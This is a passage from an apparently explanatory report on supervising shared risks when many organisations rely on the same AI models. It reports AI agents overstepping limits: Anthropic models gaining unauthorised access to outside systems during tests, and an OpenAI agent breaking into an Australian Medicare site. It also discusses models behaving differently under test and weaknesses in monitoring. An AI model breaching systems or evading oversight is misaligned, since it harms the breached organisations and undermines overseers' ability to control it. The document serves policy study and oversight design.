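AI may make it easier to predict how firms would respond in such an exercise. The Bank of England's system-wide scenario relied on managers' predictions of their own behaviour, but a supervisor could run a firm's AI system through the scenario and record what it does. Danielsson and Uthemann have proposed that authorities connect their own AI to private firms' systems to answer this kind of question. The answers would be reliable only if the firm used the same version and instructions in a real crisis, and if the system did not behave differently when it detected a test.

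### Where the financial powers stop

Under the British and EU rules, a supplier is critical because of the harm its failure could do to finance. The supplier of a foundation model used by every hospital but only a few small banks would not qualify. Once regulators have designated a supplier, they oversee only its services to financial firms, not its services to the courts, schools and hospitals that may use the same model.

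Those other users might benefit by accident. If regulators made a provider fix a fault that caused outages, the provider would probably fix it for everyone. But other users could also lose out if the provider ran short of computing power, because a provider that had promised regulators it would keep serving the banks might cut off its other customers first.

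## Who can see a risk spread across many organisations using one model?

A deployer usually sees too few cases of a rare fault to recognise it. The provider sees far more, but often does not learn what harm they did and may have reasons to keep quiet about them. A public supervisor could combine what deployers and the provider know if it had the data, the skill and a legal duty to look.

### One error in 10,000

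Suppose a model misreads a document once in every 10,000 uses, and 5,000 organisations each use it 1,000 times in a month. That makes 5 million uses and about 500 errors.

| Errors at one deployer | Share of deployers | Number of deployers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | About 4,520 |
| One | 9.0% | About 450 |
| Two or more | 0.47% | About 23 |

Two similar errors might make somebody suspect a pattern, but fewer than one deployer in 200 has two. If staff notice one error in five, only about one of the 5,000 deployers will notice two.

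Ordinary mistakes make the fault even harder to detect. If the model also gets 1% of its answers wrong for unrelated reasons, a deployer has about ten errors in a typical month. The count can easily be seven or thirteen by chance, so the deployer can't infer the fault from one extra error.

Someone who could see all 5 million uses could find the fault much more easily. Suppose it affects only one rare type of form, which accounts for one use in 1,000. A single deployer handles about one such form a month. All deployers together handle 5,000, and the model gets about 550 wrong, compared with about 50 at its usual error rate. Sorting the errors by type of form would quickly reveal the fault.

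The example assumes the fault is spread evenly across hospitals, but real faults may not be. If only 50 hospitals used this form, the fault would cause about ten errors a month at each, and they would have a good chance of noticing. Deployers are least likely to notice faults that are rare at every organisation.

### Three partial views

| | Deployer | Provider | Supervisor with power to collect data |
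|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Its own | Most use on the provider's computers | Whatever others must report |
| What happened afterwards | Often | Seldom | Through complaints, appeals and accident records |
| Copies on customers' machines | Its own | Little or nothing | If deployers report them |
| Rival models | Only those it uses | Nothing | Yes |
| Ability to fix a fault | Can stop using the model | Can change the model for most users | Can order a change, if the law allows |

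Reed and colleagues point out that developers know their models' limits and how they tend to fail, but not how other organisations will use them. An organisation that deploys the AI knows its own work and understands what would go wrong if the AI failed, but may not know about weaknesses that others have already found.

They give several reasons why this knowledge may never reach the user. A supplier may keep it confidential for commercial reasons, or may not realise that it has created a risk. A risk can also come from how different companies' components work together, so nobody could have found it by examining one component.

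The person affected sometimes knows more than any of these organisations. A claimant whose form the model misread knows that the insurer was wrong to refuse the claim. But the claimant probably doesn't know that a model read the form, and has no way of finding other people whose forms it misread.

Deployers could in principle share the errors they find, but an insurer that admits to wrongly refusing claims gives its competitors and its customers' lawyers information to use against it. Similarly, each bank that dealt with Archegos knew its own exposure but not the total.

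### What a provider can learn from its traffic

A provider that runs the model on its own computers receives requests from thousands of deployers, so it could do the sorting in the example. But it first needs to know which answers were wrong. When an insurer sends a claim form to a model, the provider may hold the form and the answer. It does not normally hold the letter the insurer then sent, or learn whether an employee overruled the model or the claimant won an appeal.

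The provider also sees only part of the problem. If 2,000 of the 5,000 deployers ran their own copies of the model, the provider would miss about 200 of the 500 errors. If a rival's model had the same fault, neither company would know that the problem was twice as large as it looked.

Anthropic's main tool for studying how people use its Claude models is Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio. As Anthropic (2026) explains, a researcher writes a question, such as what type of guidance a person is asking for, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the study. The system groups the answers into categories. The researcher sees the categories and the percentage of conversations in each, but never the conversations.

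This protects users' privacy, but it makes mistakes hard to catch. A badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and nobody can read the originals to check. Anthropic's staff deal with this by rewording their questions over several weeks.

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, design their own studies with the tool, each covering about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data by outside researchers. The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations people handed Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

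The outside studies left out the customers who matter most for common exposure. Anthropic explains in an appendix that the pilot used no data from its business plans or from companies that connect their own software to Claude, so an insurer's claims system would not have appeared in it. Even if it had, only about 25 uses in a sample of 250,000 (0.01%) would contain the error in the example, and a researcher would be unlikely to find them without already knowing what to ask.

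Anthropic's economic research does cover some business use. In a January report, Anthropic (2026) analysed records from November 2025 that included requests sent directly to Anthropic by customers' software. Its measures included how complex the tasks were, how much Claude did on its own and how often it succeeded. A June report by Anthropic (2026) linked usage data to a survey of users, one way to learn about experiences that conversations do not record.

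These studies were meant to describe how AI affects work, and they would be poorly suited to finding a shared fault. Anthropic measured success by asking Claude to judge it. If Claude misreads a form when processing a claim, it may well misread it again when asked whether it processed the claim correctly. A different company's model would be a somewhat better judge, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

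### When providers check themselves

A provider that finds a fault still has to decide whether to tell anyone. It could lose customers or be sued if it announces the fault, and rivals could learn who its customers are if it discloses detailed usage figures.

Providers also keep research secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, and METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, but readers outside the company have to take much of the argument on trust.

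A review from the previous month better shows what the public can miss. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), written in August, argued that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), compared that claim with the evidence in the report's internal version. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

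The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. Because of these examples, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful outsider who read only the public version would have been too confident in that monitoring.

The review is limited evidence here because it was fairly brief and relied only on the internal report. Anthropic could also have blocked or censored it, though it removed nothing. The detailed description of monitoring in Anthropic's report covers the company's own use of its models, so METR's criticism does not show how well Anthropic monitors its customers' traffic. The criticism does give a reason to doubt that anyone can judge a provider's monitoring from its published account alone.

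A provider can also miss things without hiding anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts, or records of the models' work, and announced three such incidents in July 2026.

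The scan had missed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

Few outsiders could have run a search of that size. But Anthropic could look for web addresses, which appear in the transcript when a model reaches the internet, whereas a misread claim form leaves no similar trace. Anthropic found the fourth incident because an outside organisation was going to look at the files, which is a reason to have outside review.

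### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, and the dated record of the incident shows how long such news can take to spread. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

OpenAI was running the agent internally, without its public models' usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent broke into a site that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data.

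OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after looking back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's security staff first saw the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard about the incident nine days after the email was sent.

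OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it, and the government took another nine to tell the people who would have to deal with the consequences. Only the second delay could have been due to the provider withholding information. The first arose because it is hard to find one bad run among billions, and the third happened entirely inside the government.

The direct harm was small. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

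The case involved one agent and one victim, so it is not an example of common exposure. It is useful because the agency had to learn from the provider what had happened on its own website. A deployer unaware of a fault in its model would depend on the provider in the same way.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found that both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first disclosure were inadequate. It recommended that the government consider mandatory AI safety reporting with deadlines. It also accepted that AI developers have "the greatest visibility" of their models' behaviour and emerging risks, so mandatory reporting would still rely on what developers find and pass on.

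### Can an outside evaluator fill the gap?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading AI companies give evaluators such as METR ongoing access much like that of an employee. He compared this to how banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to providing such access.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison. Gyges argued that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thought an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

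METR's October review, published a month later, counts somewhat against the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. The objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank cannot tell its supervisor to leave or decide which of the supervisor's findings other authorities may read. METR's reviewers had little access in October and published everything they wrote. In November they had much better access, but Anthropic removed most of their best evidence.

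The evaluator METR mostly studies what models can do and whether they behave as intended. It could examine a provider's search for shared faults, but it has no right to collect an insurer's appeal records or a hospital's accident reports.

### What a supervisor could add

A public supervisor could find something in those records that neither the provider nor the deployers can see. Suppose 40 insurers each refuse 1,000 claims a year, with 20 using Model A and 20 using Model B. Customers normally win appeals against 3% of refusals, or 30 a year at each insurer. A fault in Model A raises this to 4%, or 40 a year.

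An insurer with 40 lost appeals might reasonably blame bad luck, and the provider of Model A does not see the appeals. A supervisor who added up the results would find about 800 lost appeals among users of Model A and 600 among users of Model B, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

The gap would not prove that Model A was the cause, because insurers that chose it might have more complicated customers or be stricter. The supervisor could check what happened to each insurer's appeals when it changed models. It could then ask the provider to test Model A on the disputed claims, since the appeal figures might indicate a problem without identifying its cause.

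To do any of this, the supervisor has to know which model and version each insurer uses, including any model built into software the insurer bought. Financial regulators have begun to collect registers of suppliers, but only for finance. A supervisor would also need different organisations to record outcomes in roughly the same way, and courts, schools and hospitals have no common measure of a wrong decision.

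Skill is also a problem. The Australian review found that the government's incident-handling procedures were well designed for malicious attacks but not for recognising something as new as an AI agent breaking in by itself. After the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator, the head of the Australian Computer Society asked where people able to test the models and investigate incidents would come from.

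It also has to be somebody's job to look for these shared risks. Otherwise an AI supervisor's data could go unused, as the Bank of England's analysis did before 2008.

### Leaving it to the provider

The main argument for relying on providers alone is speed. They already have the traffic, they know the models best, and they can often repair a fault for every deployer within hours. Nobody has to send private conversations to a second organisation that might leak them. Providers also want to keep their customers. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o without waiting for a regulator.

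But the people annoyed by that update were OpenAI's own users. A model that wrongly refuses insurance claims harms claimants, who are not the provider's customers and did not choose the model. The insurer may not complain, since it saves money on each refusal. Competition therefore gives a provider a good reason to fix faults its customers dislike, but a weaker one to look for faults that harm other people.

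Provider monitoring alone would also fail to show when several companies' models share a fault, and it would miss most of what happens on customers' own machines. If a provider repaired a fault without disclosing it, deployers would not know to correct their earlier decisions.

### Relying on a public view

A supervisor can look at several providers at once and has no customers to keep. It can also consider people who are not anyone's customers. One model's errors can reach fields as separate as hiring and lending, so someone responsible for only one field would see only part of the damage.

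But a supervisor working only from public records would be slow. Appeals against insurers' refusals might take a year to reach it, and by then the provider could have replaced the model twice. It would miss errors caught before they caused harm, which are often the earliest warning. It would also miss people who never appealed, who may be the ones a wrong refusal hurts most.

A supervisor that collected all the traffic would solve part of this, but it would then hold medical questions, legal documents and business secrets from much of the economy. It would also need computing power and staff on the scale of a provider's to make sense of them. For most purposes, asking the provider a precise question would work better.

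### Providers report and a supervisor compares

In a mixed arrangement, providers would search their own traffic and report what they found, and a supervisor would compare the reports with one another and with outcomes. The supervisor could notice that two providers had described the same fault in different words. If it saw a pattern it couldn't explain, such as the appeals against users of Model A, it could also require the provider to search its traffic for the cause.

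This would catch more than either party could alone, but its success would depend on what providers had to report. Suppose they had to report any fault that had caused at least 1,000 errors. If three providers each found 400 errors of the same kind, none would have to report them, although the total would be 1,200. A fault spread across providers could then go unnoticed, which is the same problem the rule was meant to fix among deployers.

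Providers would also have to count errors in the same way. One might count a misread form only if the deployer complained, while another counted every misread form that its own tests flagged. The more careful company would then seem to have the worse model. Hacker and colleagues cite research by Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario on a similar difficulty in European law, where specialists from different fields can each measure systemic risk defensibly and get incompatible results.

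Australia is moving towards the reporting half of this arrangement. Its planned regulator could impose "significant penalties" on AI companies that fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents or refuse independent checks of their models. A break-in is fairly easy to recognise as something to report. But if a model misread 500 forms at nearly as many organisations, a rule written for events like break-ins might not require the provider to report it, because no single error would count as an incident.

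## What would system-wide supervision of AI consist of?

A system-wide supervisor of AI would need to know which organisations depend on the same models, warn them about shared faults, limit their dependence on any one model, and help them recover when it fails. People have proposed tools for each job. The most detailed proposals concern warnings about dangerous models inside the companies that make them. Much less work has been done on the hospitals, insurers and other organisations that use those models.

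### A reporting channel

Pranav Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* contains the fullest design, which adapts the bank rules written after 2008. Supervision would start with the models that providers use internally for research, testing and production work, and would extend to products for outside customers in a later phase. Providers often use their most capable models themselves before selling them, and few rules apply to a model that a provider never intends to sell. At first, the supervised system would be the group of companies that develop AI, and deployers would matter only as people whom a bad model might reach.

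Mehta borrows the reporting channel from a 2024 proposal by the Federation of American Scientists. "Finders" report a problem to a public coordinator, which judges how serious it is and passes it to a group of "defenders" who have agreed in advance how to respond. A finder could be a provider's test team, an outside contractor, an independent researcher or a government evaluator. Finders would report dangerous abilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches, and hidden faults such as backdoors.

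Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak, which is a way around a model's safeguards, in one provider's research agent. That provider can repair its own agent, but it cannot know that a rival reported the same jailbreak a week earlier. The coordinator would have both reports. Mehta wants it to raise an alarm when the same kind of jailbreak works at two or more providers within a set period, or when several providers cross a danger threshold at about the same time. It would also track things that could make providers fail in similar ways, such as shared training data, cloud suppliers and test suites.

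In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, would receive the reports, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would assess them. Neither can force a provider to report, so the scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot. Mehta also accepts that bank regulators needed decades of reporting before they could measure the links between banks, and that nobody yet has similar measurements for AI.

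### Three measures of risk

The first of Mehta's measures estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

compute at risk = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the amount of computation used to train the model, *A* is its autonomy and *R* is its reach. Autonomy and reach range from 0 to 1. A model scores 1 for autonomy if it can act as freely as the most autonomous system observed so far, and 1 for reach if it affects as many users and other systems as the most widely deployed model.

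Another measure estimates how thoroughly people have tested the model:

weighted testing hours = sum of (hours × independence × access)

An hour of testing counts in full only if the tester is independent of the provider and can examine the model's internal workings. The remaining measure is a robustness score from 0 to 1, which reflects how consistently the model behaves safely when people attack it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks.

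A model with high compute at risk, little testing or low robustness would face stricter requirements, which Mehta calls "buffers". The provider would have to isolate the model, restrict its tools, slow its rollout or arrange more independent tests. It would not set money aside, because AI has no counterpart to capital.

The appendix applies the measures to an imaginary "Model X", a research agent used by about 400 of a provider's staff. Its training took 3 × 10^26 calculations. It scores 0.70 for autonomy. It scores 0.15 for reach because it can write to software that other products rely on. Multiplying these figures gives compute at risk of 3.15 × 10^25. But the provider has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach 0.25. The coordinator uses these upper figures, which give 6.4 × 10^25. The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10^25, so Model X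 is in it only because the provider's disclosure was incomplete.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| **Total** | **1,680** | | | **588** |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and a robustness score of 0.75. Model X has 588 hours and scores 0.62, so its provider must stop the model from writing to other products' software until an independent audit, give it no new users or tools, and arrange more outside testing.

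To make up the missing 412 weighted hours, the provider would need about 1,370 more hours from its own team, 840 from the contractors, or 412 from an independent institute with full access. The formula therefore gives providers a good reason to give outside testers access. But the weights are placeholders, and changing them changes the total. If the provider's own team scored 0.65 for independence, Model X would have just over 1,000 weighted hours and would meet the testing requirement, though it would still fall short on robustness.

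### A tier for large providers and an index of surges

Mehta proposes designating some providers as "systemically important AI institutions" if their failure would do wide damage because of what their models can do, how much computing power they control, or how many other products depend on them. The requirements would depend on the whole company's footprint, as the surcharge on the largest banks does, as well as on each model.

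Requirements would also tighten when AI was advancing unusually fast, as measured by a Capability Surge Index. The index would be based on how quickly the designated providers' combined compute at risk had risen over recent weeks or quarters, along with benchmark results and any danger thresholds that models had crossed. It would work much like the credit-to-GDP gap. The coordinator would have to respond to it publicly but could decide not to follow it if it gave reasons.

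### Where the measures fall short

Suppose the most widely used model has 400 million users and another has 100 million, so they score 1 and 0.25 for reach. If both double their users, their scores stay the same, although twice as many people now depend on each. Autonomy is scored in the same way. Only training compute is scored on a fixed scale, but a provider can sell a model to many more customers without training it again, so that score wouldn't rise either.

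Crockett found this fault in comparing banks with their peers, because the standard moves with the group. Mehta considers that an advantage, since the standard keeps up with the industry. A moving standard helps to rank providers against one another, but it can hide a rise they all share. The benchmarks in the surge index would show some general increase in ability, but would not measure how many organisations had come to rely on the models.

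A provider's score could improve because a competitor had grown. If the most widely used model doubled its reach, Model X's reach score would halve. Its compute at risk would fall from 6.4 × 10^25 to 3.2 × 10^25, and Model X would leave the strictest tier without having changed. The supervisor could fix this by measuring reach against a set level, such as that of the most widely used model in 2026, just as a price index uses a base year.

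The robustness score would also not reflect ordinary errors. A model that always misread one rare claim form could still refuse every dangerous request and score well. So none of the three measures would detect a fault that 5,000 deployers each see at most once a month.

The bank reforms after 2008 were also less successful than the design assumes. They reduced the problem of shared risk, which Mehta writes they "have since addressed", but governments and central banks have had to stop several panics since then. Designation powers can also go unused for years, as the US Council's have, and Mehta acknowledges that they come and go with politics.

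Mendonca and Baily (2026), in *Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement*, also argue that the post-2008 approach has worked, citing a sharp fall in American bank failures. This is a microprudential measure: it tracks the soundness of individual banks, and failures can fall while a shared risk builds up.

### Other proposals, by the job they do

| Job | Proposals | What exists now |
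|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Identify critical AI suppliers; test how alike models' errors are | Registers of technology suppliers, in finance only |
| Warning | Mehta's coordinator; compulsory incident reports | Reports of serious incidents under the EU AI Act; an American clearinghouse for software flaws |
| Limiting dependence | Caps on reliance on one provider | Mostly each deployer's own policy |
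| Recovering | Backup models, shutdown plans, joint exercises | Resilience rules for some suppliers to banks; exercises on cyberattacks |

### Seeing who depends on what

Mendonca and Baily propose that regulators identify the AI providers, cloud platforms and chip makers that the financial system cannot do without. They cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have about 88% of the business market for large language models.

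Market shares do not show whether different models would fail together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. A register listing only suppliers' names could therefore make a group of deployers look more varied than it was. The study calls for "population-level correlation audits" to examine how models behave as a group. It also raises the possibility of requiring companies to disclose which model a product is built on.

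American lawmakers have concentrated on finance. In August 2026 Senators Warner and Kennedy introduced the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act*, which would give the Council duties concerning AI in the financial sector. The Council's current work includes the roundtables described in the U.S. Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series*. These cover AI's implications for financial stability, but also how firms can get more value from AI.

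### Warning the others

Financial authorities have already tried pooling what they know about a single model. In April 2026 the FSB began gathering its members' information on the risks of Anthropic's Mythos to help regulators and central banks judge the danger of autonomous cyberattacks, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This effort is close to what Mehta's coordinator would do, but it covers only finance and began after the model had alarmed people. A supervisor also needs to learn about faults that nobody has noticed yet.

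Supervisors may have to compel AI companies to provide information. At an event on recent failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI said voluntary reports from the companies were not enough. Arnold wanted mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate serious incidents, and more information about how companies use their own models.

RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes an exercise that showed what can happen without such powers. The players representing a government had no reliable way to assess a dangerous model, so they had to depend on the developer's possibly biased assessment. The government had also backed and funded the developer, which made it harder for it to act. A supervisor within the same government might face similar pressure.

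### Limiting dependence

Regulators limit how much a bank can lend to a single borrower. Mendonca and Baily suggest similar limits on how far a financial firm can rely on one AI provider.

Limiting each firm's dependence on any one model would not necessarily make the system safer, because it can make firms more alike, as happens when banks diversify in the same way. Suppose 50 banks do all their AI work with Model A and another 50 do all theirs with Model B. A new rule says that no bank may give more than half its work to one model, so all 100 banks split their work equally between the two. If Model A fails, every bank loses half its AI work, whereas before the rule 50 banks would have lost all of it and 50 none. The total loss is the same. The rule helps if a bank can operate with half its AI work, but it does harm if payments stop when either half fails.

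A limit on the whole sector would address the common exposure directly, but no bank could tell from its own records whether the sector was close to the limit. A limit could also force many customers to move to models they had chosen not to use. If no provider could have more than 25% of the business market, for example, the combined share of the three largest would have to fall from 88% to at most 75%, and the other providers' share would have to rise from 12% to at least 25%.

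Deployers are unlikely to diversify their models without a rule. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* describes a collective action problem in which each deployer does best with the most capable model, even if everyone would be safer with more variety. A supervisor could charge for the use of popular models instead of capping it, much as some economists wanted to charge banks for rising and falling with the rest of their sector. The supervisor would then have to decide how much better a popular model must be to justify the extra shared risk.

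### Recovering when a model fails

*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues for bringing AI within Britain's operational resilience rules, which cover how financial firms keep important services running. It points out that a firm's own controls cannot remove a dependency that its whole sector shares. Mendonca and Baily would require the most important providers to show that customers could switch to a genuine substitute.

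*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) offers a way to choose a substitute model. A firm scores models on each ability it needs, then names the best alternative from a different provider. The gap between the two models' scores shows how much performance the firm would lose by switching. If only one provider's model is good enough for several important tasks, the firm cannot easily stop depending on that provider. The firm must still do its own security, legal and operational checks before it relies on a substitute.

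But each firm would choose its substitute separately. If they all use the same scores, many will choose the same substitute, which may not have enough computing power for all of them at once. The substitute could also fail at the same time as the model it replaces. The consultancy Pivot Point Security (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini went down at about the same time on 20 April 2026, months before the overlapping failures of September. A substitute can also seem to work while giving wrong answers, for instance if it cannot use the software that fetches current prices.

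Joint exercises can find some of these problems. Suppose an organiser tells 60 organisations that a model they share will be unavailable for 19 days, as Anthropic's two models were in June. Forty of them plan to switch to the same substitute, but its provider can serve only 25. In a second round, the organiser tells the other 15 that they cannot switch and asks what they will do instead. The Bank of England ran two rounds in this way and found that banks and funds had conflicting plans. Another exercise could keep the model running but make its outputs wrong, to test whether anyone notices.

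Current exercises cover parts of this:

- Holland & Knight's *AI Interrupted* (2026) announced a session on 2 April for organisations from several sectors, which aimed to identify their dependencies on AI.
- The American cybersecurity agency held two exercises on AI security incidents and used them to develop a playbook for governments and companies, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*.
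- Finance ministers from the G7 approved joint drills on AI cyberattacks against banks, as Sellers (2026) reported in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*.
- Providers have made worst-case plans of their own, including for a public revolt against AI, according to Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*.

None of the organisers seems to have published a count of how many participants would turn to the same substitute.

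Mehta would add shutdown plans, modelled on the "living wills" in which large banks explain how they could close without causing a crisis. A provider would have to plan how to withdraw a model safely. The main benefit might come from writing the plan, since the provider would have to find out which products would stop working without the model.

### What the American framework of June 2026 covers

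On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that requires officials to create a classified test of AI models' ability to attack computer systems. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose.

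Under the order, the government examines models one at a time, and only for hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking would fall outside the order even if every hospital in the country relied on it. The government would also see a new model before most deployers had begun to use it, so it would find little shared dependence.

Another part of the order comes closer to a system-wide view. It created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can work together to find software flaws and distribute repairs. If 200 banks run the same faulty program, finding the flaw once could protect all of them. The clearinghouse deals with software flaws that attackers could exploit, so it would not cover a model that misreads documents.

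The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days later the government used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, and OpenAI then limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Critics from different political camps called this licensing in practice, for example in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a formal licensing system without a basis in law.

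The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that in mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Deployers therefore cannot tell whether the government has examined the model they use, or what it found. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more hopeful, arguing that the government's test could become the basis for a compulsory system. That system would still need a way to measure dependence on shared models.

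### Who would do the supervising?

In July 2026 the White House was considering an independent American regulator modelled on FINRA, the body that oversees brokers, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The industry funds FINRA, which gets its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a similar plan that week, in which technical experts would test models for dangerous abilities before release. Providers would take part voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States. Like the June framework, his plan would check each new model.

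Others want an international body. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed one that could restrain unsafe competition between AI developers, and cited international financial standards as one of its precedents, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenAI had already backed a body led by the United States that would include China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). A proposal in Fortune (2026) is modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Countries that complied would get better access to markets, and the rest would face rising costs.

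An international board could notice that the same fault had appeared in several countries, but if it resembled the FSB, it could not order anyone to fix the fault. Such a board may also be hard to create before something goes badly wrong. Chatham House (2026) observes that lasting international arrangements tend to follow disasters, as the FSB followed the financial crisis.

### Cost and false alarms

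New rules could cost so much that only the largest providers could comply, which would protect them from competition and leave deployers with even fewer models to choose from. Mehta proposes putting most of the burden on the biggest providers and very little on small or open-source projects. That works for providers, but a supervisor of common exposure also needs to know about thousands of small deployers. The supervisor could keep deployers' costs down by asking providers and software sellers for lists of business customers instead of sending every customer a form.

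The tools also differ greatly in how much they burden firms. An insurer can easily report which model it uses, but a cap on dependence could force it to use a worse one. Hedden and Raghavan's argument that monoculture does less harm than critics suppose is therefore a stronger objection to caps than to a register.

False alarms are a serious problem for Mehta's warning system. Suppose there are five providers, testers try ten kinds of jailbreak each month, and each kind has a 20% chance of working at each provider, independently of the others. A given kind then has a 26% chance of working at two or more providers and triggering an alarm. The coordinator would get at least one alarm in 95% of months, even though the providers had no weakness in common. After a year of these false alarms, people would probably stop paying attention to them.

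The coordinator could reduce false alarms by comparing the number of matches with the number expected by chance, as researchers do when they measure whether models make the same mistakes. It could also take stronger action only when the evidence is stronger. If the alarm is false, asking providers to test their models for a particular weakness would take some staff time, but ordering them to withdraw a model could stop work at thousands of organisations.

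### Capture, secrecy and abuse

A supervisor that relies on the industry for money, staff and information may come to share the industry's views. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare AI companies that pay their own evaluators with the sellers of securities who paid for their own credit ratings before 2008. FINRA tries to prevent industry influence by having more public than industry members on its board, but some people worry that public members can develop conflicts of interest too.

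Nguyen and colleagues would let providers pay for shared testing equipment but not for the work of deciding what counts as safe, and would have other institutions run the tests. Providers would commit money and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) similarly recommends that governments and civil society help write any standards that AI companies propose. These protections are sensible, but they would not end the shortage of skilled examiners, most of whom work for the companies.

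A body with early access to every leading model would also be an attractive target for spies, and some of its findings could help attackers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure: public ratings, which deployers would at least see; confidential findings for the provider; and classified details of dangerous abilities.

Mehta's rule is to assume the worst about anything a provider leaves out, which gives providers a reason to be open. Model X would have avoided the strictest tier if its provider had disclosed enough to confirm the central estimates. But the rule works only if the coordinator knows that something is missing. Anthropic's August risk report seemed more reassuring to the public than to the METR researchers who had read the internal version.

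The supervisor could also abuse its position. Mehta warns that a government could use safety reports to spy on providers, demand backdoors or punish companies it disliked, and that a later government could abuse a system built with good intentions. Mehta's protections include strict limits on how officials may use the data, the right to challenge decisions in court, and an expiry date for the system unless lawmakers renew it. Reports would not include users' data or the models themselves, which makes abuse harder but would also leave out some of the evidence a supervisor would need to find a shared fault in deployers' work.

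### What would the supervisor measure?

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody agrees on how to measure the harm. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no settled science of testing advanced models, and that a model's certificate can go out of date when the model changes. They would certify a provider's methods and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result, and would say openly that early findings are provisional.

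Mehta raises a similar worry about compute at risk and the other measures. They are estimates based on other estimates, so they could give a supervisor impressive ratios and tiers but false assurance. Auditors can check a bank's accounts, and its share price reacts to bad news, but there is no equivalent of either for a model's ability to do harm. Mehta replies that the measures are a starting point, which pilots and exercises would test and correct.

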